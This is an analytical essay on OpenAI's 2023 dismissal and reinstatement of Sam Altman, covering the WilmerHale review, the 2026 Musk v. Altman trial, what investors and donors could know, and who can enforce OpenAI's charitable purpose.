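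The staff's loyalty to Altman was the hardest thing to judge. The directors could not ask employees about it without alerting him, and even Sutskever, who worked with those employees, misjudged it. His mistake suggests that the outside directors would have struggled to do better on their own.

The board could have asked Murati whether she would publicly defend Altman's dismissal and what she would need in order to do so. They were already talking to her about him, so asking would have added little risk of a leak. Her complaints about him did not establish whether she would defend the decision, and telling her the night before left almost no time to change the plan if her answer was bad.

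Preparing for longer would have risked discovery. Suppose that acting at once gives the removal a 30% chance of holding and a value of −0.5. Waiting a few weeks to secure a successor and write a public case raises the chance to 50% and the value to 2.5. But suppose there is also a 30% risk that the chief executive finds out in the meantime and forces the directors out, which is worth −5, the same as a failed removal. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 5, or 0.25, which is better than acting at once but hardly better than doing nothing. At a 40% risk of discovery, waiting is worse than doing nothing.

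The directors could also have waited until the share sale closed, which would have removed the employees' most immediate reason to want Altman back. But Thrive would then have bought shares from employees while the board secretly planned to dismiss him. That would have been uncomfortable for directors who were about to accuse him of withholding information.

### The board's mistakes and the freedom to leave

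Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience "in board matters", and much of what happened supports him. OpenAI had three chief executives in three days. The directors looked for a permanent leader after dismissing Altman instead of before, and they had no public case ready when Murati and the investors asked for one. Some of the people who demanded Altman's return had serious complaints about him, so they could have been persuaded.

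A more experienced board would have avoided several of these mistakes. It might have had a successor whom the staff respected ready to speak on Friday afternoon, with two or three documented examples of the conduct that led to the dismissal. Some employees would probably have waited to hear more before signing on Monday, and with fewer signatures, leaving would have looked less inevitable to the rest.

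The other explanation is that OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could leave and in money and computing power that others could withhold. The directors' control of the legal entities did not let them keep the researchers. Thrive suspended its purchase within hours, before anyone knew how badly the board would explain itself. Microsoft had its subsidiary ready by the second evening. Both companies would have had strong financial reasons to want Altman back even if the board had handled the dismissal well.

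The actions of Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence for this second explanation. They knew the case against Altman better than anyone else at the company, so more information from the board could hardly have changed their view of his conduct. Yet both eventually worked for his return because they expected the staff to leave. Since even the sources of the case came to support his return, publishing it would probably not have stopped 700 other people whose payouts depended on Altman from doing the same.

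It may well be true that Murati and Sutskever gave way only because the staff were leaving, and that fewer employees would have threatened to leave if they had known what the two of them knew. If so, the board's most damaging mistakes were its silence and its failure to win Murati's support beforehand. But a good explanation would have had to persuade employees quickly, before they settled on what they expected one another to do, and while Thrive was giving them a strong reason to disbelieve it.

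The freedom to leave therefore seems the more important cause, and the board's mistakes made its effects faster and more complete. Training, better lawyers and a succession plan would deal with most of the mistakes, but they would not have given OpenAI's directors a way to pay the staff if Thrive withdrew, or to keep the staff from accepting Microsoft's offer.

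## What the 2024 review and the 2026 trial established

Altman's return settled who would run OpenAI, but not whether the directors had been right about him. Two later inquiries had far more time to examine the events around his dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed them in the winter after he was dismissed, and a federal court in Oakland heard evidence about them in spring 2026, in Musk's lawsuit. Neither produced a public finding on whether Altman had misled the board.

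### The WilmerHale review

Altman had accepted an inquiry as part of the deal for his return. The new board put a committee of Taylor and Summers in charge of it. OpenAI (2023) reported on 8 December that they had interviewed several leading law firms and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin. D'Angelo, the third director, was not on the committee, which was sensible because he had voted for the dismissal under review. But Taylor and Summers also had an interest in the outcome. They owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied to the board would have put pressure on them to undo it.

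OpenAI announced in March 2024 that, during the three-month review, the lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They looked at the complaints that had reached the old board and at further issues they found themselves. OpenAI's roughly 750 employees would write 30,000 messages in one day if each sent 40, so the lawyers saw only a small part of the record, but they could search for the relevant part. The review was a much better basis for judging Altman than Sutskever's memo, because Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people he named.

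WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal. It also concluded that the board's 17 November post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Taylor told reporters that the directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). These findings make it unlikely that the complaint about candor was a cover for another plan, such as slowing OpenAI down or handing it to Anthropic.

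The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although three of the six incidents involved safety reviews, the directors could object to a wrong account of what the safety panel had approved without believing that the model was dangerous. Campbell objected in much the same way over the release in India.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the board had acted. It found that the directors had removed Altman on "an abridged timeframe" without warning the people most affected, and had not made a full inquiry or given him a chance to respond. They had expected his removal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

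### Why "did not mandate removal" does not mean he was candid

WilmerHale concluded that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". By these findings, the board could properly have either dismissed or kept him. Both findings could be true of an honest chief executive whom the directors had misread, a careless one, or one who had misled them in ways that some boards would forgive.

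A finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is compatible with a substantial chance that he deceived the board. Suppose the lawyers had privately thought there was a 40% chance that he had concealed things on purpose. By the dismissal thresholds discussed earlier, a board that mainly feared keeping a concealer, and so had a threshold of 25%, should have dismissed him, while a board that thought dismissing an honest leader would be equally bad should have kept him. Both boards would have been reasonable, so his conduct would not have mandated removal.

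The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not rule out that the lawyers found deliberate lies to the board, because OpenAI did not explain what would have mandated removal. If the lawyers meant only crimes or fraud, Altman could have fallen well short of candor without reaching that standard. Still, WilmerHale is unlikely to have found a message in which he admitted tricking the directors, since Taylor and Summers could hardly have announced their "full confidence" in him if it had.

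The investigators had heard the accusation. In a joint statement that month, Toner and McCauley wrote that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation reinstates him* (2024). OpenAI's summary neither repeats nor rejects the accusation, and it does not explain what caused the loss of trust. Outsiders mainly needed to know the cause, since directors can lose trust in someone who deceives them or in someone they have misunderstood.

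The press often reported the result as an acquittal. Bloomberg Law, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), though the article's first sentence limits this to wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". Altman rejoined the board the same day.

### The report nobody wrote

In March 2024 reporters assumed that a full report existed. OODAloop wrote that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had published only a summary. eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026) stated that WilmerHale had given its findings in oral briefings and produced no written report. Tech Brew also reported that there was no written report, but both articles were summarising the same New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, so they amount to one source. OpenAI's statement is consistent with their version, since it mentions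 several briefings and no report.

Companies have an ordinary legal reason to avoid putting such findings in writing. Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the company announced the findings, and his lawyers would have asked for any report. Companies can often keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but this gets harder once they rely on it in public. A cautious lawyer might have recommended oral briefings even if the findings were entirely favourable to Altman.

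Oral findings are hard to use for anyone who did not hear them. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale briefed the committee, whose members were Taylor and Summers. The full board then expressed its confidence in Altman "based on the record developed by WilmerHale". OpenAI did not say whether D'Angelo heard the findings from the lawyers, or what the three directors elected that day, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, would learn of them. Without a written report, a later director who wants to know what WilmerHale concluded about a particular incident has to rely on the memory of someone who was briefed, and Summers left the board in November 2025.

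eDiscovery Today reported that employees criticised the inquiry. A forum post from the time, *An OA update*, repeated a claim that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality and focused narrowly on the dismissal. That claim is hearsay, and part of it conflicts with OpenAI's statement that the lawyers examined some issues beyond those raised with the old board.

If the claim about confidentiality is right, though, it could have skewed the interviews considerably in Altman's favor. Staff had been afraid to approach the old board in case Altman found out, and by the time of the review he was back in charge. Suppose twelve employees know something damaging about a chief executive and twelve know something to his credit. If everyone in the second group talks to the investigators but only a third of the first group does, the investigators hear twelve good accounts and four bad ones.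 Sutskever's memo had the opposite bias, since he was collecting evidence against Altman. The documents would have corrected some of the bias in the interviews, because they included messages employees had sent before they had to decide whether to talk to the investigators.

Taylor defended the outcome without discussing particular incidents. He called Altman's dismissal "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman" and said the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo was one of the three directors at that point, so he had apparently come to support Altman after voting to dismiss him. The review may have reassured him, or he may have decided that nobody else could run the company after November.

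The board also created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Those changes suggest that the new directors took some of their predecessors' complaints about information seriously, even though they endorsed the executive the complaints were about.

### How the lawsuit produced testimony

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purposes and enriching themselves. Whether Altman had been candid with the directors in 2022 and 2023 was a side issue, relevant to how far the jury should believe him and whether the nonprofit's board could really control the company.

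The lawsuit still revealed far more about his candor than the review had. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process called discovery. Witnesses can face penalties for refusing to answer, and they commit perjury if they lie on purpose. Sutskever's deposition, Brockman's diary and Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's new board became public through discovery.

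The trial also removed most of the reasons the directors had for staying silent in November 2023. People generally cannot sue a witness for defamation over testimony, and by 2026 Murati and Sutskever had both given evidence in their own names.

Four former directors (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Zilis) and Murati gave sworn evidence that raised doubts about Altman's candor. But Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his outside investments. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and told the jury he believed he was trustworthy.

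When Musk's lawyer asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The jury therefore heard a lot about how Altman had treated the directors and much less about why they might have thought modest evidence was enough to dismiss him.

### What an oath adds to a press report

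Before the trial, much of the case against Altman came from unnamed people. Readers could not tell whether two anonymous sources were the same person, or whether a source had seen an event or only heard about it. The sworn testimony fixed both problems. Sutskever's deposition is the best example. OpenAI's lawyer made him explain where each claim in his memo had come from, and he said he had never checked some of them, which he would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

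An oath mostly helps against lying, however, and much less against bad memory. Suppose that a witness will report an event 90% of the time if it happened. If it did not happen, there is a 15% chance that she will honestly misremember it and a 5% chance that she will invent it. Someone who started at 50% and then read her account in a newspaper should think it 82% likely that the event took place. If an oath cuts the chance of invention from 5% to 1%, the figure rises only to 85%. (These numbers are invented, and a witness with a strong motive to lie would make the oath more valuable.)

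By 2026, witnesses were recalling conversations from three years earlier and had read a great deal about them since, which made their memories less reliable. Documents from the time, such as Kwon's Slack message about GPT-4 Turbo, are therefore more valuable than most of the court testimony.

Oaths are also less useful for establishing motives than events. A court can convict someone of perjury for denying that a meeting took place if others can prove that it did. Altman testified that he had not meant to deceive the board, and Murati testified that, as she understood it, he had not told her the truth. Because each was describing a state of mind, it would be very hard to convict either one of perjury.

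### A verdict about dates

The trial began in late April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed his federal case on 5 August 2024. The American Bazaar reported that the cut-off dates were therefore 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for a third. Musk argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier.

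Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case up to August 2026, explains that the verdict form began with questions about the time limits, and that jurors who found a claim too late had to skip the questions about OpenAI's conduct. They therefore never decided whether its leaders had broken a charitable trust. The form contained no question about Altman's honesty towards his board. The ChatGPT launch that annoyed the directors came after all three cut-off dates.

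The jury was only advisory, because the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had the final say on claims of this kind. She accepted its verdict at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She confirmed the decision in a written order two days later.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but a finding that Musk sued too late does not establish his motives. Musk correctly said that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". They deny this, and the jury did not find it.

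### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* described the case as already on its way there, which was a little early. Other parts of the lawsuit are unfinished, and a party normally has to wait for a decision on all of them before appealing. On 19 May Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. By August, according to Mondaq, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. (Musk's company xAI did file one in July, but MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) concerns a different case.)

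An appeals court would review the judge's ruling more than the jury's opinion. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. If Musk won the appeal, he would presumably get a decision on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a charitable trust, which is a different question from whether Altman misled the directors. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, said of the substantive issues that "it's not quite clear whether we ever will get to see them," in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

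The remaining claims are mostly about competition and are unlikely to reveal much about what Altman told his board. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, for example by restricting where OpenAI's investors could put their money. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business, and Musk and xAI denied those claims in August.

The public may not learn much more. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* quotes her hope for a "just, speedy and inexpensive resolution". The mediation is confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether it took place and whether the parties settled.

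### The private inquiry and the public trial compared

| | WilmerHale review | *Musk v. Altman* |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Three months | More than two years from the first filing to the verdict |
| Who controlled it | Two directors who had joined under the deal for Altman's return | Musk and the defendants, under a federal judge |
| Power over witnesses | They cooperated with the board's lawyers | The court could compel them, under oath |
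| What became public | A summary | Testimony and many exhibits |
| Published answer on candor | None | None |

The 2024 review cost much less than the 2026 trial. A board can pay for three months of a law firm's time whenever it has doubts about an executive. Hardly anyone could have paid for a lawsuit like Musk's, and few of those who could would have wanted to unless they were very angry with OpenAI.

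The delay also made the testimony less useful, because it came too late for the employees deciding whether to sign the letter and for anyone who wanted to weigh it before OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure. The share sale that Thrive suspended in November 2023 had valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By the time of the verdict, the company was worth $852 billion.

The trial's power to compel testimony probably mattered less than the fact that its evidence was public. WilmerHale could not force anyone to talk, but OpenAI's statement describes broad cooperation, and the lawyers had the company's records. They may well have seen most of what came out in court. They also interviewed people a few months after the events instead of two or three years later. If they had published their findings on each incident when the review ended in March 2024, the public would probably have had a better account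 of Altman's candor than it got from the trial.

The parties' interests distorted both inquiries. Taylor and Summers needed a stable company, and the least disruptive finding was one that blamed neither side too heavily. They announced roughly that. They also had to work with Altman afterwards, so they had good reason to find out privately whether they could trust him.

In court, Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was a liar, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that his accusers were unreliable. Each side tested the other's claims harder than WilmerHale is known to have done. But neither had much to gain from asking whether Altman was careless with the truth without meaning to deceive anyone, which was the explanation the directors most needed to rule out. It would have weakened Musk's case and embarrassed OpenAI's chief executive.

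## What investors and donors could observe

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by November 2023, yet it knew no more than the public about why the directors had dismissed Altman. It had followed OpenAI closely for years, but mostly to judge whether the company would make money. Investors can learn a good deal about that from accounts, sales figures and contracts, and they worry mainly about fraud and lost value. The directors accused Altman of neither, and an investor could have read every account and contract without noticing the behavior they objected to.

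### What Microsoft asked about

In January 2023 Satya Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription, and two weeks later he asked how many people had signed up. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, OpenAI then had six million daily users, which was all it could handle, and had turned away 50 million people. Only two months earlier, Toner and McCauley had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT existed. (Altman's answer, in a court filing, is that the board had been talking for months about building a chat product, though he probably did not email the directors about this release.)

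In the texts, Nadella asked Altman specific questions about a product that was already public, most of which could be answered with a number. Such questions are much easier to answer frankly than a general question about whether anything worrying has happened, so the texts don't show that Altman preferred his investor to his board.

Microsoft's leaders also understood the contract well. When OpenAI set its cap on investors' profits in 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noticed that the cap was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She did not think it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but considered it Altman's decision. This weakness in OpenAI's main promise about its purpose was no problem for Microsoft, which expected to earn far more by selling OpenAI computing power.

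In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, Brad Smith projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, the investment would break even at a 14% chance of success (13 divided by 92). Doubts about Altman's candor would have changed Microsoft's decision only if they lowered its estimate of OpenAI's chance of commercial success below 14%.

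A false assurance about safety might not lower investors' chances of a profit. If a chief executive tells his board that a model has passed a review when it hasn't, the company can release the model sooner, and the investors gain unless something goes wrong. The directors had to care about the false assurance even if the model sold well, because their duty was to the mission.

### The search for an offence

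Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before OpenAI's board told Altman he was fired. Minutes after the announcement, Nadella called Reid Hoffman to ask whether he knew more than the board had made public, according to The Information's *Behind OpenAI Meltdown*. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had left OpenAI's that March.

Nadella also asked OpenAI's directors about the phrase "not consistently candid", according to a CNBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. He told the jury that he got no clear answers and thought there might have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought a director should have contacted OpenAI's largest investor before the dismissal.

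Hoffman later told Farrow and Marantz of the New Yorker that his own calls had turned up no embezzlement or sexual harassment. Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave OpenAI's board, and Hoffman was privately unhappy about it, according to people who spoke to Albergotti (2023), in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*, though he had said publicly that he left voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict. So he was not simply protecting a friend. But he was a Microsoft director, and Microsoft needed OpenAI to survive, which gave him some interest in finding that Altman's dismissal was a mistake.

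Hoffman's result was probably correct. OpenAI later announced that WilmerHale had concluded the dismissal did not arise from concerns about the company's finances or its statements to investors. But OpenAI's staff already had an internal memo, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure*, that attributed the decision to Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". A search for embezzlement could not confirm or refute that charge.

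A misleading statement to a board can be detected only by comparing what the executive said with what was true, whereas embezzlement leaves a gap in the accounts and harassment leaves a victim who may be willing to talk. Microsoft knew about its own release of GPT-4 in India, but it was not in the room when Altman briefed the directors without mentioning the release. The directors knew what Altman had told them, but at first they did not know about the release. Neither Microsoft nor the board had reason to think anything was wrong based only on what it knew.

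Someone looking for one serious offence would also miss a pattern of small ones. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow interviewed more than a hundred people and found no single conclusive piece of evidence, but an accumulation of smaller episodes. Farrow added that Altman tends to tell different groups "possibly conflicting things" that make each feel he shares its concerns. If that is right, an investor who asks other investors about him will hear a fairly consistent story.

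Finding no offence can even make a lack of candor slightly more likely. Imagine that an investor starts with a 20% chance that the chief executive committed a clear offence, a 40% chance that he misled his board without committing one, and a 40% chance that he did neither. The investor's search would uncover 80% of clear offences and cannot detect misleading statements. If it finds nothing, the chance of a clear offence falls to about 5%, and the other two rise to about 48% each. (The numbers are invented, but the chance that he misled the board will rise whenever the search can rule out only the other charge.)

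Nadella seems to have concluded differently, attributing the dismissal to jealousy and poor communication. The directors were largely to blame for that, since they had given him no example. Hoffman was more careful, telling a conference nearly three weeks after the dismissal, "I still don't think we fully know," according to Newsio's *Ex-OpenAI director Reid Hoffman says we still don’t ‘fully know’* (2023).

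### Microsoft's own complaints

By 2026, several unnamed senior Microsoft executives had told the New Yorker that the company's relationship with Altman had become fraught. One said that Altman had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements", in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

These are four different accusations. Renegotiating a contract is ordinary business, and Microsoft had benefited from it. In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and the caps on Microsoft's returns ended. Reneging is more serious, but a court can usually decide whether someone has broken a contract. Only the charges of misrepresentation and distortion resemble what the directors alleged, and the executive gave no public example of either.

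The dispute behind the complaints concerned Amazon. OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft as the exclusive cloud provider for its "stateless" models, which keep no memory between requests. On the same day, it announced a $50 billion deal that made Amazon the exclusive reseller of its platform for AI agents. Microsoft executives argued that the Amazon deal could conflict with Microsoft's exclusive rights. OpenAI says it does not, and a Microsoft representative said the company was "confident that OpenAI understands and respects" its legal obligations.

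By May 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI had amended their agreement so that any cloud provider could offer OpenAI's products. Microsoft could deal with its grievance without deciding whether Altman was honest, because it knew which right was at stake, had the contract in writing and could negotiate over it. OpenAI's directors could not have settled their complaint this way, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it has nothing to trade for better information.

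### What Musk knew as a donor

A donor usually knows even less than an investor, and may receive only a thank-you letter and an annual report after giving. Musk was an unusual donor because he gave an estimated $38 million to $44 million and also served as OpenAI's co-chair until he left the board in February 2018. He claims that Altman and Brockman deceived him about turning the nonprofit into a for-profit business. If he is right, he missed the deception even though he had once seen the organisation as a director.

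OpenAI responds that Musk agreed in 2017 that a for-profit structure was necessary, and that the talks ended when OpenAI refused to give him full control. Gold and Delouya reported that Altman told the jury Musk had wanted "total control" of a for-profit OpenAI at first and had promised to reduce it later. When the co-founders asked what would happen to the company if he died, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it to his children.

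Altman testified that Musk had also pushed to merge OpenAI with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever testified that joining Tesla "would kill a dream". OpenAI's lawyer cited an email in which Musk said OpenAI had no chance of success without investment from a large technology company. Musk presented himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

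Altman didn't believe Musk would ever give up control, because in his experience the leaders of successful startups rarely do. This was a reasonable way to judge a promise that was easy to make, and a director could have applied the same reasoning to Altman.

The evidence from 2017 makes it hard to believe that Musk opposed every for-profit structure, but it doesn't rule out that he was deceived. A donor can propose a for-profit company under his own control, lose the argument, and then keep supporting the charity because its leaders tell him it will remain one. Brockman worried about roughly this in his diary, where he wrote that it would be a lie to profess commitment to the nonprofit and then convert it three months later. Sutskever, however, testified that he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He was close to the negotiations, but he also holds a very valuable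 stake in the company Musk was suing.

At least one outsider suspected that OpenAI's donors did not know about its plan for a commercial arm. In March 2018, after Microsoft learned of the plan, Scott emailed Nadella, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business. He evidently did not know that the largest donor had spent part of the previous year negotiating over a for-profit company. Microsoft had little reason to find out what the donors knew, and sixteen months later it announced a $1 billion investment in the commercial arm.

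Musk also had a source of information that few donors have. Zilis, who joined the board in 2020, kept him informed of its decisions, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). According to Mint, she testified that one of her roles was to "facilitate communication for the greater good" between Musk and the other founders.

Musk testified that he began to seriously question OpenAI's direction when Microsoft invested billions of dollars, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. But he had already written on Twitter in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer asked Nadella whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 partnership, the 2020 licence for the GPT-3 model or the $10 billion investment of 2023. Nadella said no each time. His answers prove less than the lawyer wanted,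 because Nadella had discussed Musk's public criticism with colleagues in October 2020 and could hardly have thought Musk approved.

Musk could learn about the structure and the money from the public announcements, but not whether the people in charge still meant to put the charity's purpose first. He had left the board before they chose the capped-profit form. The jury's finding that he sued too late did not settle whether they had misled him about their intentions.

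### The complaints at Loopt and Y Combinator

People had complained about Altman's honesty long before OpenAI's board did. In December 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior employees at Loopt, his first company, had twice urged its board to dismiss him over what they called deceptive and chaotic behaviour. The board kept him, and one of its members later told Farrow and Marantz that the attempts had not been serious.

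Farrow and Marantz also reported that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners were frustrated enough to complain to Paul Graham. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, then apparently had a frank talk with Altman. Afterwards Graham told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time".

Altman says that Y Combinator never fired him and that he did not resist leaving. Graham also denies removing Altman and has given a different account of the remark about lying. As he remembers it, a partner told him after Altman resigned that some partners had been unhappy. Graham replied that Altman had told him they were all happy, so Altman "was either out of touch or lying to us".

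A listener could easily remember that sentence without its first half. But "all the time" is an odd way to describe one mistake about the partners' mood, and Farrow and Marantz say they also relied on records from the period. Daring Fireball finds it conspicuous that Graham has denied specific claims without saying Altman is honest. But Graham was answering an article about whether he had removed Altman, so he had no particular need to vouch for him.

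Graham's account resembles the later complaints at OpenAI. Altman told the people overseeing him that others were content, much as he later told directors and colleagues that a panel, a lawyer or another director had agreed. But Graham added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor was also mistaken about this. If honest and dishonest presidents all give the same assurance, a false assurance is no evidence of dishonesty. Graham says he and his colleagues have since learned to ask the partners directly.

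OpenAI's directors might have learned about some of this when Altman became chief executive in 2019, if they had hired him from outside and called his former colleagues. They had no occasion to, because he was a co-founder who already helped to run the organisation. The public record would not have told them much either. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman was becoming its chairman. A few months later it changed the post to say he had no formal position there, and then it deleted that line as well. (A securities filing still listed him as chairman in 2021. Altman says he learned of this only much later.)

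Newspapers reported the complaints about Sam Altman's time running Loopt a month after OpenAI dismissed him, and more than a decade after he had left Loopt. Until then, the people who knew about the complaints had little to gain by repeating them, and a startup employee who criticises a well-connected investor may find it harder to raise money later.

One of the old complaints reached OpenAI's directors before they voted, as a third-hand claim about Y Combinator in Sutskever's memo. It came too late to affect Altman's appointment, and because it was third-hand, it could add little to the case for removing him.

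Even a complete record of the complaints about Altman might not have changed an investor's mind. Many founders have former employees who call them chaotic or slippery, and some of the stories about Altman are trivial. Colleagues remember him claiming to be a ping-pong champion and then proving to be one of the worst players in the office; he says the claim was probably a joke. When Musk's lawyer asked him in 2026 whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." An investor who turned down every founder with stories like these would have missed some very profitable companies, including OpenAI.

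### Stability AI and Builder.ai

Investors have put pressure on the leaders of other AI companies when the accounts showed financial problems. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in 2022 in a round led by the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed. In June 2023 Forbes reported that its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had a history of exaggeration, including about his qualifications and the company's partnerships. Mostaque disputed the article.

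That November, Bloomberg reported that Coatue had written to the company in October to call for his resignation. Coatue blamed his leadership for the loss of senior staff and the company's weak finances. Forbes later reported that Stability had expected about $11 million in revenue for 2023 against costs of more than $150 million. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. He said he wanted to work on decentralised AI and pointed out that his shares still carried a majority of the votes.

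Coatue could ask for a new chief executive without deciding whether Mostaque was honest, because it could count the executives who had left and compare the company's bills with its income. Coatue may also have worried about the alleged exaggerations, and Mostaque may have left for the reason he gave.

Builder.ai, another London company, sold a service that was supposed to use AI to make building an app easy. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that human programmers did much of the work the company credited to AI. The company disputed this and said it combined human programmers with AI. Investors kept funding it despite the report, including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in 2023.

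In early 2025 Builder.ai replaced its chief executive and brought in auditors to examine two years of accounts. According to Bloomberg, the company had told creditors to expect about $220 million in revenue for 2024, roughly four times the true figure. In May a lender seized $37 million from Builder.ai's accounts, and the company entered insolvency. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate sales. VerSe called the allegation baseless.

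Builder.ai's revenue figures were wrong for a long time before it collapsed, and Microsoft was among the investors who missed this. If the report about VerSe is right, real invoices and real payments can also mislead an auditor. Still, sales can be checked, because customers can say whether they bought anything and banks have records of the payments. Once Builder.ai's new managers had doubts, auditors could replace the old revenue figure with a more accurate one within months.

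OpenAI's assurances about safety had no comparable check. The safety panel kept records, and Toner found the error about GPT-4 by asking for them, but nobody outside management had the job of comparing those records with what Altman told the board. There was also no accepted standard for what a safety review had to include, so an outsider who confirmed that the panel had approved a model would not have known how much that approval showed about the model's safety.

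OpenAI's purpose was even harder to check. Satya Nadella, who ran Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor in 2023, acknowledged in court that he was not aware of any full-time employees at OpenAI's nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants or research it had produced. He could run Microsoft well without knowing what the nonprofit did.

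## Who can enforce a charitable or public-benefit purpose

Microsoft could press OpenAI over the Amazon deal because the two companies had a contract. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, but members of the public have no such contract and cannot sue OpenAI for abandoning that purpose. The law gives the right to sue, known as standing, to a few people, most of whom depend on OpenAI's executives for information.

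### Who can act for a charity

If a director of a charity believes its chief executive is spending money on a profitable product that does little for the charity's purpose, she can ask for records and raise the matter with the other directors. If a majority agree, the board can dismiss the chief executive or order management to change course, and it doesn't need a court's approval to do either. OpenAI's directors used this power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they cited his lack of candor, not his goals.

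If the majority disagrees with her, she can vote against the plan and ask for the minutes to record her reasons. California also lets a director of a charity formed there sue over a breach of its charitable trust. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and a director's right to sue is much less clear under Delaware law. Her best option is probably to write to the state attorney general, who can investigate, negotiate, and ask a court to block a transaction or recover the charity's assets.

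The attorney general acts for the people the charity is meant to help. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities that operate in the state but are incorporated elsewhere, so OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of both Delaware and California.

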